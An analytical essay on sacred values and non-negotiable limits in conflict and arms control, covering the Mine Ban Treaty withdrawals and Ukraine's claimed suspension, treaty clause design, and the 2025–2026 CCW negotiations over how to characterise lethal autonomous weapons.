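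Laboratory experiments of this kind mostly tested North American students on imaginary cases in which they had no stake. In *Sacred bounds on rational resolution of violent political conflict*, Ginges, Atran and colleagues (2007) instead surveyed people living with a real conflict: 601 Jewish Israeli settlers, 535 Palestinian refugees and 719 Palestinian students, half of whom identified with Hamas or the smaller group Palestinian Islamic Jihad.

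All the participants opposed the compromises, but only some ruled out a trade however great the benefit to their people. The researchers called these people moral absolutists. Among the settlers, 46 per cent were absolutists about giving up any part of the "Land of Israel". Among the students, 54 per cent were absolutists about both Jerusalem and the refugees' right to return to their former homes inside Israel. Roughly four in five of the refugees were absolutists about the right of return.

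The researchers then randomly assigned participants to one of three versions of a hypothetical peace deal. In one experiment with settlers, the basic version required Israel to give up 99 per cent of the West Bank, accept a Palestinian state and take in no refugees. The second version added a billion dollars a year from the United States for a hundred years. The third left out the money but required the Palestinians to give up their claim to a right of return, which the text described as sacred to them. In one of the student experiments, the Palestinians would give up sovereignty over East Jerusalem, and the added money was $1,000 a year for every Palestinian family for ten years.

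The extra benefit made participants who were not absolutists less angry about the deal and less supportive of violent opposition to it, but it made absolutists angrier and more supportive of violence. In some experiments the benefit was a life of peace and prosperity instead of cash, so the absolutists' reaction does not seem to come only from a distaste for money.

The symbolic concession softened the absolutists' reactions. It roughly halved the odds that Palestinian students would express intense anger and disgust, and that refugees would report joy on hearing of a suicide attack. Among settlers, it cut the odds of intense support for a violent response to about a quarter. Participants did not become more confident that the deal would succeed, which suggests they were responding to the gesture itself. However, the overall fall in settlers' support for violence narrowly missed the usual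 threshold of statistical significance, even on a one-sided test.

The random assignment makes this good evidence of how people react to an offer, but weaker evidence of why absolutists react differently, because the researchers measured absolutism and could not assign it. The symbolic concessions may also have had practical value. The basic deal already kept the refugees out of Israel, but a settler might reasonably think that a claim given up now would be harder to revive in twenty years. The participants were also members of the public answering survey questions, while treaty delegates work under instructions and may never have to say how they feel.

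Atran and Axelrod (2008) partly address that last worry in *Reframing Sacred Values*, because they also interviewed leaders on both sides. Ginges and colleagues quote two similar interviews from 2006. Ghazi Hamad, a spokesman for the Hamas-led government, said that if Israel apologised for the Palestinians' "tragedy in 1948", the two sides could then discuss negotiating over the right of return. Isaac Ben Israel, a former Israeli general, said that Israel could deal with Hamas once it felt that Hamas had recognised Israel's right to exist as a Jewish state. Each man wanted a statement from the other side before he would discuss terms. The interviews don't show whether either government would have followed through.

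### Objections and later evidence

Economists tend to suspect that sacred values are only "pseudo-sacred". They reason that nobody can devote all their time and money to a single value, so everyone must trade at some point, and a refusal may just be a way of holding out for more. Atran and Axelrod reply that one can describe any refusal this way afterward, by saying the person wanted glory more than cash, but the description predicts nothing. They mention the Lakota Sioux, who have refused hundreds of millions of dollars in compensation for the Black Hills.

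They also asked the families and supporters of Palestinian suicide bombers how much compensation a bomber's family should receive. Respondents found 10,000 dinars more acceptable than 100,000, and a million much less acceptable than either. Someone holding out for a higher price should have preferred the larger sums. Interviewees explained that a small payment made up for a lost wage or a demolished house, while a large one would make it look as if the bomber had died for money.

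Much of the supporting evidence comes from the same research group. In The Dish's *Sacred Conflicts* (2012), Scott Atran writes that he, Jeremy Ginges and Douglas Medin found that material offers could also backfire among Indonesians, Indians, Afghans and Iranians. The Iranian case is the most relevant to weapons treaties because it concerned the country's right to nuclear capability, which originally had no religious meaning. A more recent article, *What Sustains Wars*, draws on Atran's interviews and warns that attempts to buy off committed fighters "could well backfire".

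*Revealing the zone of possible agreement between parties in conflict* used a different method and reached a more hopeful result. It estimated how representative samples of Israelis and Palestinians valued 256 possible peace deals, and found 55 that both groups preferred to the status quo. The popular deals included freedom of movement, access to holy sites, prisoner releases and recognition of Israel as the nation state of the Jewish people. That recognition is close to what angered absolutist students in 2007.

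The two results are compatible because a deal can appeal to a population on average while enraging a minority who will fight it. The later study also calculated each deal's value from the values of its parts, an approach that suits people who are willing to trade. The later study still undermines any claim that sacred values leave nothing to negotiate. But a leader who relied on the average alone might sign one of the 55 deals and only then learn how many people were ready to use violence against it.

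### Telling a tactic from a conviction

The 2007 experiments suggest that a negotiator who doubts the other side's red line can test it by offering something in exchange for dropping it. A large enough offer should succeed if the line is a tactic, but it should make matters worse if the line is a conviction, in which case an apology or some act of recognition may achieve more. The test is risky because an offer that fails this way insults someone whose signature the negotiator needs. A skilled bluffer can also pretend to be insulted. It may be wiser to try the symbolic concession first. This requires little materially, but the side making it may have to give up something it holds sacred itself.

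A government's conduct is better evidence than its tone of whether it means what it says about a limit. It probably does if it has kept to the limit to its own disadvantage when nobody was offering anything in return. A government that calls autonomous weapons immoral while ordering them for its own army probably doesn't mean it, or is at least divided on the question. Schelling observes that it is easier to prove something true than to prove something false, because the honest party can open its books to an auditor. Few governments will disclose comparable records of what they would accept, however, and he concedes that an observer can seldom tell a deliberate tactic from an instinctive or accidental one.

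A state's silence about a limit doesn't show that the limit is negotiable. Trager (2024), in *Diplomatic Calculus in Anarchy*, argues that a state that is ready to fight may hide its resolve, because revealing it would give the other side time to prepare. The two may then go to war over a demand that the other side might have granted if it had known. Most theories of signalling describe the opposite problem, in which irresolute states pretend to be firm by copying resolute ones.

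Anwar Sadat's case shows how hard it can be to tell a sincere limit from a bargaining tactic. In November 1977 the Egyptian president told the Israeli parliament that his nation's soil was holy and not open to bargaining. Margalit describes this as a familiar bargaining move that leaves the other side little room, and calls it a gamble that succeeded. He adds that holy language makes a commitment very hard to revoke, even for someone who adopted it as a tactic. Yet in the autobiography that Atran and Axelrod quote, Sadat called his mission to Israel "truly sacred". He may have been both sincere and tactical, and his listeners had no way to separate the two.

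According to Margalit, negotiators can also get around such a deadlock by redescribing what is in dispute. Jews and Muslims who cannot divide sovereignty over the Temple Mount in Jerusalem might be able to agree on who uses it and when. This can work whether the refusal is tactical or sincere, so the negotiators do not need to find out which.

### Syria in 2013

A declared line can also fail because the government that drew it does not enforce it. In August 2012 President Barack Obama said that the United States would treat "a whole bunch of chemical weapons moving around or being utilized" in Syria as a red line, and that this would change his calculus. By Schelling's standard it was a poor line, because "a whole bunch" is a matter of degree and Obama did not say what he would do. When his administration concluded in June 2013 that the Syrian government had used chemical weapons on a small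 scale, he increased support for the rebels.

On 21 August 2013 a sarin attack on Ghouta, near Damascus, killed hundreds of people. President Obama said he had decided on a military strike but would first ask Congress to approve it. Congress looked likely to refuse, and the United States did not strike. In September the United States and Russia agreed instead that Syria would give up its chemical weapons, and by the following summer it had handed over about 1,300 tonnes.

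A political scientist writing on the blog Duck of Minerva found this outcome consistent with bargaining theory. Obama mainly wanted to be able to say he had upheld the norm against chemical weapons. Bashar al-Assad and his Russian ally mainly wanted Assad to stay in power. Because the two sides had such different priorities, each could get what it wanted most. The agreement probably did more for the prohibition than a few days of bombing would have, but it left Assad free to keep killing Syrians with conventional weapons.

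The damage to American credibility is harder to establish. Schelling warned that a concession can expose an earlier commitment as a fraud and make an adversary sceptical of the next one, and Obama's critics said this had happened. But Daryl Press, in *Calculating Credibility* (2005), had argued from earlier crises that leaders judge a threat mostly by the power and interests at stake in the present dispute, and give little weight to whether a state backed down before.

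Later events in Syria do not clearly favour either view. International investigators found that the government used sarin again in April 2017, as one would expect if Assad had stopped fearing punishment. This time the United States, under Donald Trump, fired 59 cruise missiles at a Syrian air base within days. A year later, according to the international chemical weapons inspectorate, a Syrian helicopter dropped chlorine on the town of Douma, killing 43 people.

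## Treaty clauses that protect a prohibition

Syria joined the Chemical Weapons Convention in 2013 as part of the deal that spared it an American strike, so its later sarin and chlorine attacks violated the treaty. No clause can stop a government that is willing to violate a treaty. Treaty lawyers have the narrower task of removing in advance the legal excuses a government might offer for making an exception.

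### "Never under any circumstances"

In Article I of the Chemical Weapons Convention, reproduced by the Federation of American Scientists, each party undertakes "never under any circumstances" to develop, produce, stockpile, transfer or use chemical weapons, to make military preparations for using them, or to help anyone else do so. The phrase closes a gap in older law. When Britain, France, the Soviet Union and many other states joined the Geneva Protocol of 1925, they kept the right to use gas against an enemy that used it first, so between those states the protocol banned only first use. A party to the Chemical Weapons Convention may not use gas even in retaliation, in self-defence or to avoid losing a war.

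The Biological Weapons Convention of 1972 has almost the same words, "never in any circumstances". Its first article covers developing, producing, stockpiling and acquiring the weapons but leaves out using them. In 1996 the parties agreed that use would break the treaty too, since nobody can use a weapon without first having it. The 1997 Mine Ban Treaty, in UNMAS's *Convention on the Prohibition of the Use, Stockpiling, Production and Transfer*, opens with an equivalent promise about anti-personnel mines. (UNMAS is the United Nations' demining service.)

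The CCW is less strict. Under its Article 7, states that have accepted one of its protocols must still follow it among themselves when a state outside the protocol joins the war. They don't have to follow it toward that state unless it accepts and applies the same rules, although customary law may still protect its soldiers. The same would be true of a CCW protocol on autonomous weapons unless its drafters wrote something stronger.

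### Reservations

If a treaty has no clause on reservations, a state that joins it may attach any reservation compatible with the treaty's object and purpose. States often disagree about whether a reservation is compatible. Article 19 of the Mine Ban Treaty avoids this dispute by forbidding all reservations. Article XXII of the Chemical Weapons Convention forbids reservations to the treaty's articles but allows compatible ones to its technical annexes. The Biological Weapons Convention has no clause on reservations.

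A state can still declare how it understands a treaty. Canada and Australia, for example, expected to fight beside American forces that might use mines. When they joined the Mine Ban Treaty, they declared that merely taking part in such an operation would not count as assisting a prohibited act. Other parties may think this reading is too generous, but the declarations are not formally reservations, so Article 19's ban on reservations does not settle whether they are acceptable.

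### When the other side breaks the rule

Under Article 60 of the Vienna Convention on the Law of Treaties, a serious breach by one party, such as using nerve gas in a war against another party to the Chemical Weapons Convention, normally gives the other parties grounds to suspend the treaty. A state that the breach specially affects may suspend the treaty between itself and the offender. If the breach radically changes every party's position, any party except the offender may suspend its own performance. The drafters wrote this second rule with disarmament treaties in mind, because a state that has given up a weapon is exposed as soon as a rival rearms.

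Article 60(5) makes an exception for provisions "relating to the protection of the human person" in treaties of a humanitarian character. One side's breach does not release the other from these provisions, so an army may not starve its prisoners even if the enemy starves the prisoners it holds.

Lawyers dispute whether a weapons ban is a provision of this kind. Switzerland proposed the exception with the Geneva Conventions in mind, which mainly protect the wounded, prisoners and civilians in enemy hands, whereas a weapons ban limits what an army may own and fire. Practice Source's *Ukraine Symposium* nevertheless applies the exception to the Mine Ban Treaty. Robert Kolb, an international lawyer at the University of Geneva, is more cautious in the Lieber Institute's *Ukraine's Suspension of the Anti-Personnel Mine Ban Convention* (2026). He regards the treaty as primarily a disarmament treaty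 and only partly a humanitarian one, but he too thinks Article 60(5) would probably prevent one party from suspending it because another had broken it.

Article 60(5) protects particular provisions rather than whole treaties, which allows a middle position. A ban on laying mines directly protects people who might step on them, while a deadline for destroying stockpiles protects them only indirectly. A wronged party might therefore be free to stop destroying its mines but not to lay them. Drafters who want more certainty can include their own rule on breaches, because Article 60(4) lets such a rule prevail. The phrase "never under any circumstances" is arguably already a rule of this kind.

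These rules apply to states that have joined, but reciprocity can also keep states from joining. The states most likely to need a promise that holds whatever the enemy does also find it hardest to make. UNODA (2025), the UN's disarmament office, quotes Armenia as saying it will join the Mine Ban Treaty only if others in its region make a similar commitment. Azerbaijan says it has stayed out because of Armenia's military posture.

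### Why no weapons ban is clearly peremptory

Article 53 of the Vienna Convention makes a treaty void if it conflicts with a peremptory norm when states conclude it. Margalit's comparison with rotten compromises relies on this rule. A norm is peremptory only if the international community of states as a whole accepts that it allows no exceptions. In 2022 the International Law Commission, the UN body that prepared the Vienna Convention, listed eight examples, including the prohibitions of genocide, slavery and torture, and the basic rules of international humanitarian law. The commission named no weapon, but it said the list was incomplete.

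The ban on chemical weapons is the best candidate for a peremptory norm, one that no state can ever be free of. Nearly every state belongs to the treaty, and governments that use gas almost always deny it. The treaty lets its parties withdraw, but this is only weak evidence against peremptory status, because states may also withdraw from the conventions against genocide and torture, and nobody infers that they may then commit either. A stronger objection is that few governments have said they regard the ban as peremptory rather than merely binding. The case for the ban on anti-personnel mines is much weaker, since the United States, Russia, China and India have never joined the mine-ban treaty.

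The rule against indiscriminate attacks may also protect a prohibition indirectly. If the rule is peremptory, as the commission's list suggests, no treaty can authorise states to use a weapon that nobody could ever aim at a military target. But lawyers would have to prove that each weapon fits this description, and the argument would cover only the weapon's use, not its manufacture or storage.

### Prohibition by purpose

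The biological and chemical weapons treaties define what they prohibit mainly by its intended use. Under Article II of the Chemical Weapons Convention, a toxic chemical is a chemical weapon unless its owner intends it for a permitted purpose, such as industry, medicine or protection against gas, and holds it in types and quantities that fit that purpose. Lawyers call this the general-purpose criterion, and it allows a waterworks to hold chlorine for treating water but makes chlorine a chemical weapon when someone packs it in a barrel to drop from a helicopter.

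The criterion extends the ban to new chemical weapons before they are listed. In 2018 attackers in Salisbury, England, poisoned a former Russian spy with a nerve agent of the Novichok group. The treaty's lists of chemicals for declaration and inspection did not include these agents until 2020, so a ban limited to the lists would have permitted them until then. Because of the criterion, making one as a weapon already violated the treaty.

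The drawback is that intentions are hard to inspect. The Soviet Union joined the Biological Weapons Convention, which has no inspectors, and secretly built the largest biological weapons programme in history. Governments can also interpret the permitted purposes too broadly. The Chemical Weapons Convention allows toxic chemicals for law enforcement. In 2002, Russian forces ended a siege in a Moscow theatre by pumping in an anaesthetic gas that killed more than a hundred hostages. It took the parties until 2021 to decide, over Russia's objection, that spraying such drugs does not count as law enforcement.

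### Prohibition by design

The CCW's 1995 protocol on blinding lasers defines the forbidden weapon by its design. Its test has several parts, and a weapon must satisfy all of them to fall under the ban:

- The weapon is a laser weapon that its makers specifically designed to cause permanent blindness.
- Blinding is its only combat function or one of its combat functions.
- It blinds "unenhanced vision", meaning the naked eye or an eye behind ordinary corrective lenses.
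- The loss of sight is irreversible, uncorrectable and seriously disabling, which the protocol sets at less than 20/200 vision using both eyes.

Under the Protocol on Blinding Laser Weapons, states may not use or transfer laser weapons designed to cause permanent blindness, but they may still make and store them. They may also use lasers to find ranges, guide bombs, dazzle people temporarily or destroy optical equipment. A laser that hits a gunsight may blind the soldier looking through it, but the prohibition does not cover blindness that is incidental to a legitimate use. Article 2 requires only that armies take all feasible precautions to avoid permanently blinding people.

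This narrowness helped states agree on the protocol by consensus, before armies had used such weapons widely, and without giving up the military lasers they already relied on. It also makes the ban easier to evade. A laser that can blind people is illegal only if somebody designed it to do so. The test therefore still depends partly on the designer's purpose, and a manufacturer can describe its product as a device for disabling sensors.

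Small changes to a design test can affect which weapons a treaty covers. A 1996 CCW protocol covers mines "primarily designed" to explode when a person comes near. The drafters of the Mine Ban Treaty dropped "primarily" so that a state could not avoid the ban by giving a mine a second function. They excluded anti-vehicle mines, even those with devices that explode if someone tampers with them. The definition also excludes mines that a soldier sets off by remote control, because the victim does not trigger them.

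The 2008 treaty on cluster munitions, which scatter many small bombs over an area, exempts weapons with fewer than ten submunitions if each submunition weighs more than four kilograms, can detect and engage a single target, and has electronic mechanisms to destroy or disable itself. These conditions were meant to spare civilians from unexploded bombs. But opponents of autonomous weapons worry about one of the required features, the ability to find a target without human help.

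### The right to leave

A party to the chemical or biological weapons treaty may withdraw with about three months' notice if it decides for itself that "extraordinary events" connected with the treaty's subject have jeopardised its supreme interests. Under Article 20 of the Mine Ban Treaty, a departing state must explain its reasons in full to the other parties, the UN secretary-general and the Security Council, and wait six months. If it is in an armed conflict when the six months end, it remains a party until the conflict is over. The cluster-munitions treaty has the same rule. The chemical weapons treaty has no such wartime restriction, so a country at war could lawfully leave it in about three months.

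At the final talks on the mine ban, in Oslo in September 1997, the United States demanded several changes as a condition of signing, including an exemption for its mines in Korea. The other delegations overwhelmingly rejected its amendments, according to the Arms Control Association, a research group in Washington. For the ban's supporters, the ban was non-negotiable in the bargaining sense, even though holding to it meant that the strongest military power did not sign.

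Lithuania was the first country to leave either treaty. Its parliament voted in July 2024 to withdraw from the cluster-munitions treaty, although Lithuania had never held these weapons. The government argued that Russia was using them in Ukraine and that Lithuania could not rule out any means of defending itself. Dozens of other states expressed regret or concern. Five countries then withdrew from the Mine Ban Treaty. Their dates of notice come from the Anti-Personnel Mine Ban Convention's *Final report* (2025), which the parties adopted at their annual meeting that December.

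| State | Treaty | Notice | Withdrawal took effect |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lithuania | Cluster munitions | 6 September 2024 | 6 March 2025 |
| Estonia, Latvia, Lithuania | Anti-personnel mines | 27 June 2025 | 27 December 2025 |
| Finland | Anti-personnel mines | 10 July 2025 | 10 January 2026 |
| Poland | Anti-personnel mines | 20 August 2025 | 20 February 2026 |

The Arms Control Association's *Countries Leave Mine Ban Treaty* describes these withdrawals as the largest number of exits from a humanitarian disarmament treaty. All five governments cited Russia's invasion of Ukraine as their reason. In a statement carried by Counter-IED Report, Finland said it had assessed its defence needs in a worsened security environment and remained committed to the treaty's humanitarian aims. The military argument is that mines are a cheap way to slow an invading army along a border too long to garrison,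 and that Russia, which never joined the treaty, lays them freely.

The other parties responded mildly. In their report, they noted the withdrawals "with regret" and called them a setback, but acknowledged that the five states were exercising their national sovereignty under Article 20. All five were still parties and attended the meeting, which may explain the tone. Eighteen states, among them Austria, Mexico and South Africa, reaffirmed their "unwavering commitment" in *Championing Humanitarian Disarmament and Mine Action*, a joint statement from the Champions of the Secretary-General's Campaign. Norway, which borders Russia, also signed it. Human Rights Watch's *States Should Protect Civilians, Defend International Law* (2025) described the withdrawals as "harmful, albeit lawful".

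The five states still belong to the CCW's 1996 protocol, under which armies must generally fence, mark and guard their minefields or use mines that destroy themselves. But the protocol only limits how they use a weapon they had promised never to use, and some of their preparations are large. According to The National's *Landmine casualties hit five-year high as refugees return to Syria* (2026), Poland intends to acquire almost 15 million mines from its own manufacturers. Polish officials have also mentioned exporting them to allies. Finland, which destroyed more than a million mines after joining the mine ban, plans to start producing a million new ones in 2028.

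### Ukraine's claimed suspension

Ukraine could not leave in the same way, because Article 20 would have postponed its withdrawal until the end of the war. Instead, on 18 July 2025 it informed the UN secretary-general that it had decided to "suspend the operation" of the Mine Ban Treaty. Norwegian People's Aid explains in *Ukraine remains bound by its obligations under the Anti-personnel Mine Ban Convention* that Ukraine relied on Article 62 of the Vienna Convention, which deals with a fundamental change of circumstances.

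According to the Lieber Institute's *Tentative Remarks on Ukraine's Suspension of the Ottawa Convention*, 299 of the 334 members of parliament present voted for the suspension, and hardly any prominent Ukrainians opposed it afterward. Ukraine has a strong case that the treaty is unfair, because it denies the invaded country a weapon that the invader uses.

The legal case for suspension is much weaker. Kolb examines the possible grounds. The treaty has no suspension clause. One could argue that a state's right to withdraw includes the lesser right to suspend, but then the conditions on withdrawal would also apply, and the suspension would have to wait for peace. The Vienna Convention allows suspension if all the parties consent, but they have not. It also allows suspension in response to another party's breach, but Russia is not a party. Nor is compliance impossible for Ukraine, even if it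 puts Ukraine at a disadvantage.

The last ground is a change of circumstances. Its conditions are so strict that, by Kolb's account, no international tribunal has found them met since the Vienna Convention entered into force. He still thinks Ukraine could argue that it joined on the unspoken assumption that it would never face an aggressor with mines while having none itself. He adds that the test is whether the parties actually foresaw the change, not whether they could have, and that actual foresight is harder to show.

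Article 20 seems to me to answer most of this.

The drafters foresaw that a party at war might want to leave, so they postponed any withdrawal until the war ended. Russia was also already outside the treaty when Ukraine ratified it in 2005. Human Rights Watch's *Challenging Ukraine's Mine Ban Treaty Suspension* (2025) goes further and argues that Article 62 does not apply to armed conflict at all.

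Even a valid ground would not have taken effect immediately, because Article 65 of the Vienna Convention requires a state to notify the other parties and normally wait at least three months. If any of them objects, they must seek a settlement. Responsible Statecraft reported that, in a letter of 29 July 2025, the UN's disarmament chief left the dispute to the parties. Belgium, Austria and Switzerland objected on 17 October, just within the three months, and Norway and Colombia objected later. France, Ireland, New Zealand, Australia and the United Kingdom also sent letters or made statements.

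Campaigners worried that the December 2025 meeting would produce a vague outcome. The International Campaign to Ban Landmines told the delegates that a suspension could amount to a forbidden reservation, and asked for categorical language. Norwegian People's Aid (2025) wanted the words "suspensions are not allowed". The parties adopted nearly that wording, affirming that the treaty does not allow the suspension of its operation or obligations, and they addressed Ukraine as a state party.

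Ukraine has acted as though the suspension were valid. In its June *Statement on Compliance to the Mine Ban Treaty Intersessional Meeting* (2026), Human Rights Watch still treated reports of Ukrainian violations as unconfirmed and asked Ukraine to investigate them. By November, it stated outright in *Landmines* (2026) that Ukraine had acquired, produced and used newly assembled mines, including some that drones deliver. Human Rights Watch helped found the campaign against mines, but it has little reason to exaggerate here, since the finding damages the treaty it defends.

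Under Article 8, a majority of the parties can send a fact-finding mission of up to nine experts to a state whose compliance is in doubt. In December 2025 the parties chose a milder response and asked Ukraine for a "cooperative dialogue". Several of the objecting governments had condemned Russia's invasion and were supplying Ukraine with weapons, and they would have found it awkward to treat Ukraine as the offender.

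Treaties can make a prohibition absolute without giving anyone the power to check compliance, and this gap is common. In *What 80 Years of Arms Control Teaches Us About Military AI*, Wan, Tefera and colleagues examined 128 arms control agreements from 1817 to 2021 and found that nearly 40 per cent had no oversight.

### Exceptions or exits

The five lawful withdrawals were consistent with the words "never under any circumstances", which govern what a state may do while it is a party. Article 20 separately covers how long it remains one. None of the five claimed an exception while still a member, so in the legal sense the limit worked as its drafters had designed it to.

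The mine ban did worse as a moral commitment. Five governments said they were leaving because a neighbour with a large army threatened them, but the promise was supposed to hold even then. Perhaps they had never believed that mines were wrong whatever the danger, and had joined because they felt safe. They could also say that they had changed their minds about the facts, and that a modern army can mark its minefields and clear them later. The ICRC's *Any use of anti-personnel mines, by anyone, anywhere and under any circumstances* (2026), a statement from the opening day of the parties' next meeting, condemns all use of these mines, including by states outside the treaty. Anyone who holds that view must think that the five had no right to abandon the commitment, even though they followed the procedure.

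The rule against leaving in wartime probably made early departures more likely. A government that expects an invasion and might want mines has to leave while it is still at peace. Ukraine is an example of a country that waited. Kolb raises a related worry that the rule will discourage states from joining such treaties. Dropping the rule would remove the pressure to leave early, but it would also let a state leave when soldiers are most tempted to use the weapon and civilians most need protection.

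Drafters could instead omit a withdrawal clause. The International Covenant on Civil and Political Rights has none, and when North Korea tried to leave it in 1997, the UN replied that it could do so only if all the other parties agreed. Few governments would accept that for a weapon they might one day want, so the treaty would probably have fewer members from the start. The same tradeoff applies to the withdrawal terms in proposed AI agreements.

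The damage from the withdrawals can also be exaggerated. The Mine Ban Treaty still has 162 parties, and 157 of them report having no stockpile. Lebanon joined during a conflict of its own. Mines and other explosive remnants killed or injured at least 6,929 people in 2025, the most since 2020, but the withdrawals explain little of that. Myanmar and Syria had the most casualties, and neither had ever joined the treaty. The larger risk is that other states with dangerous neighbours will follow the five, and it is too early to tell.

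The remaining parties might have kept Poland and Finland by allowing fenced minefields along threatened borders. But this would have resembled the Korea exemption that negotiators refused the United States in 1997, and every party with a hostile neighbour could have asked for the same. The parties kept the rule intact and lost five members, four of which have since made plans to develop, buy or produce mines.

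## Disputes over what counts as an autonomous weapon

A prohibition covers only the weapons that fit its definition, and states have struggled to agree on what an autonomous weapon is. They have had much less trouble defining mines; Poland and Finland left the Mine Ban Treaty without ever disputing what a mine is. SIPRI (2025), a peace research institute in Stockholm, found that states were still divided on how to define autonomous weapons after more than a decade of talks. Folha de Pernambuco's *Países chegam a acordo sobre como definir armas autônomas* reports that Nicole van Rooijen, who directs Stop Killer Robots, said states had not agreed on any definition before September 2026.

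The CCW's parties call their wording on autonomous weapons a "characterisation" rather than a "definition". A characterisation commits them to less, because it can guide discussion without fixing the scope of a treaty that some of them don't want. Fitting the characterisation does not make a weapon illegal, since the prohibitions come later in the text and apply to only some of the systems it covers.

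### The December 2025 wording

The GGE on LAWS's *Rolling text* (2025), the expert group's draft of 18 December, characterises a lethal autonomous weapon system (LAWS) as a "combination" of at least one weapon with other technology, working together as a unit. The unit must be able to "identify, select, and engage a target" with no human operator intervening "in the execution of these tasks". Three clauses, A to C, qualify this characterisation. Acheson (2026) reported in *GGE Informal Consultations Show Cautious Optimism and Remaining Concerns* that the chair explained his latest changes to observers online in January.

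The word "combination" matters because the parts of a weapon can be far apart. One drone may find a tank and pass the tank's position to a second drone, which destroys it. If each machine counted separately, a government could say that neither was autonomous.

Delegations disagreed more about "identify" than about any other verb. The chair's draft for the September 2025 session had only "select and engage". Several delegations supported this wording, while a few insisted on restoring "identify" from earlier drafts. Varella (2025) explains in *Make It or Break It* that the delegations understood the word in two ways. Some took it to mean recognising that an object on the battlefield matches a target profile, a stored description of what to attack. Others took it to mean drawing up the profile.

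On the second reading, the characterisation would cover only machines that write their own target profiles. The ICRC warned that this would leave out many autonomous weapons. For example, it would exclude a munition that flies alone for hours and strikes anything with the radar signature of a particular air-defence system, because people wrote that profile. The chair issued new suggestions on 3, 4 and 5 September, according to Reaching Critical Will's *Documents from the 2025 CCW Group of Governmental Experts* (2025), and the last of them used ICRC language to explain the word in a separate clause.

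By December the text included "identify" again, and Clause A now provided that a system still counts as an autonomous weapon even if a human operator sets the parameters of its targets. This largely addresses the ICRC's concern, since writing a profile is one way of setting parameters. But choosing one particular tank could also count as setting a parameter, so the clause might cover a missile that a soldier aims at that tank, which hardly anyone considers an autonomous weapon.

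The conjunctions between the verbs also matter. Drafts from late 2024 and early 2025 had "identify and/or select, and engage", so a machine that selected and engaged targets was covered even if a person identified them. The December text joins all three verbs with "and", so a government could now argue that its system falls outside the definition because an analyst identifies the targets and the machine only chooses among them and fires. "Select or engage" would have been too broad, because it would have covered much of what modern armies already use. A heat-seeking missile engages its target without help once a pilot has fired it, and a program that ranks possible targets arguably selects them.

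What counts as intervention is just as unclear. Under the phrase "in the execution of these tasks", a person who launches a drone or steers it to the area has not intervened, and neither has a sailor who watches a gun select a target and fire, and could stop it but doesn't. Someone who presses a button to approve each shot has intervened, on the plain meaning of the words, even if the approval is close to automatic. In March 2003 an American Patriot battery mistook a British Tornado jet for an incoming missile and shot it down, killing both crew members. The soldiers at the controls had decided to fire, but a British inquiry found that they had been trained to react quickly and trust the system's software.

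Public information often does not show how large a part people played in a particular attack, according to Anews' *Why is the world struggling to regulate ‘killer robots’?* (2026).

### The word "lethal"

The group's mandate refers to *lethal* autonomous weapon systems. Varella lists China, India, Israel, Japan, South Korea, Russia, Ukraine and the United States among the states that wanted to keep the word "lethal" because it is in the mandate. Brazil, Ireland, Mexico, New Zealand, Norway, Sweden, Switzerland and others wanted to drop it. They argued that the law of armed conflict does not classify weapons by whether they kill, that lethality is an effect of using a weapon rather than a feature of it, and that autonomous weapons can also injure people or damage property.

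Those who would leave "lethal" out of the definition have the stronger legal argument, because the law applies to a bomb that destroys an empty bridge just as it does to one that kills soldiers. The mandate is a reason to keep "lethal" in the group's title, but it does not show how the word should affect a definition.

The chair kept the word "lethal" but tried to stop it from narrowing the definition. He first defined it as the capacity to cause death to a person, then dropped that definition within the week. Under clause B of the December version, a LAWS remains one even if it can be used without killing anyone, for example to damage objects or cause injury. An anti-missile gun is therefore not excluded just because it normally shoots at missiles. The clause offers less basis for including a weapon that never kills, such as a sentry robot that fires only rubber bullets, because it assumes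 the system is already a LAWS.

### Weapons already in service

Clause C leaves the whole characterisation open to change and mentions "the possible exclusion of certain types of systems". Varella says an earlier version of this clause responded to states that feared the text would unintentionally cover some weapons.

Many navies have weapons that could count as autonomous. Since 1980, American warships have carried the Phalanx, a radar-guided gun that can detect, track and fire at incoming missiles by itself. Around the end of the 1980s, Israel developed the Harpy, a small aircraft that circles until it detects an enemy radar and then dives into it. Israel sold it to China, India, South Korea and Türkiye, among others. A captain with seconds to stop a missile will not want to wait for a human to approve each burst, and few campaigners object to guns that shoot at missiles over open sea.

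The case for leaving such weapons out is therefore strong, but excluding them by type would cause problems. Later versions of the Phalanx can also fire at small boats, which have people in them. New software can change what an old weapon attacks without changing how it looks, and a manufacturer would have an incentive to present a new drone as a variant of an excluded one. It would be safer to keep these weapons inside the definition and permit them under conditions, such as firing only at objects. France made a similar point about the whole text in 2025 when it asked for a wide characterisation, and other delegations added that falling within it would not make a system illegal.

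### The September 2026 wording

The adopted characterisation is paragraph 25 of the group's final report, and the parties settled it late. UNODA (2026) lists separate suggestions from the chair on this paragraph alone, dated 31 August, the first day of the last session. The United Nations' *Group of Governmental Experts on Emerging Technologies* (2026), a meeting transcript, shows that on 3 September, with a day and a half left, the chair asked delegations not to discuss the paragraph yet because he might still change it.

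The next night, the group adopted wording that describes one or more weapons able to work together to identify, select and engage a target with force and without human intervention, according to InfoCom's *ΟΗΕ* (2026) in Greek and ICT Business in English. Both accounts are second-hand, so the official English may differ in detail. The adopted wording keeps all three verbs from December and adds the reference to force, which probably excludes machines that only track or photograph a target.

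Shortly before the adoption, the chair stated his understanding of the paragraph for the record, according to an unofficial, machine-made United Nations transcript. He called the paragraph a working characterisation and stressed that the words "is capable of" govern all of it. On that reading, the test is what a system can do, including in a mode that its crew has switched off. He also said that the group had considered defining these weapons by the purpose of their design or by their primary function, but had not adopted those proposals. A manufacturer therefore can't take a drone outside the text by advertising it as a reconnaissance aircraft, although the makers of a laser can use that kind of argument under the CCW's protocol on blinding lasers.

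The more important change is in clause A, which now has two sentences. The first keeps the December rule, so a system still counts when people give it a set of possible targets or a description of them. The second, judging by the chair's explanation, excludes systems that people send against a "specific group of targets". He said this means a grouping that the personnel planning or carrying out the attack have determined themselves, such as a particular formation. If people specify only a category and the system works out which objects belong to it, the characterisation still covers that system.

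Suppose a commander sees ten tanks parked beside a wood in drone footage and sends a munition to destroy them. The characterisation does not cover the munition, even if its software decides which of the ten to hit. It would cover the munition if she instead told it to patrol the district and attack any tank of that model. The distinction is sensible, because in the first case a person has looked at the actual targets. But the chair gave no limit on the size of a group or on how much time may pass between the sighting and the strike. A commander could call every vehicle in a town a single formation. The tanks may also have gone by the time the munition arrives, and a recovery vehicle with civilian mechanics may be in their place.

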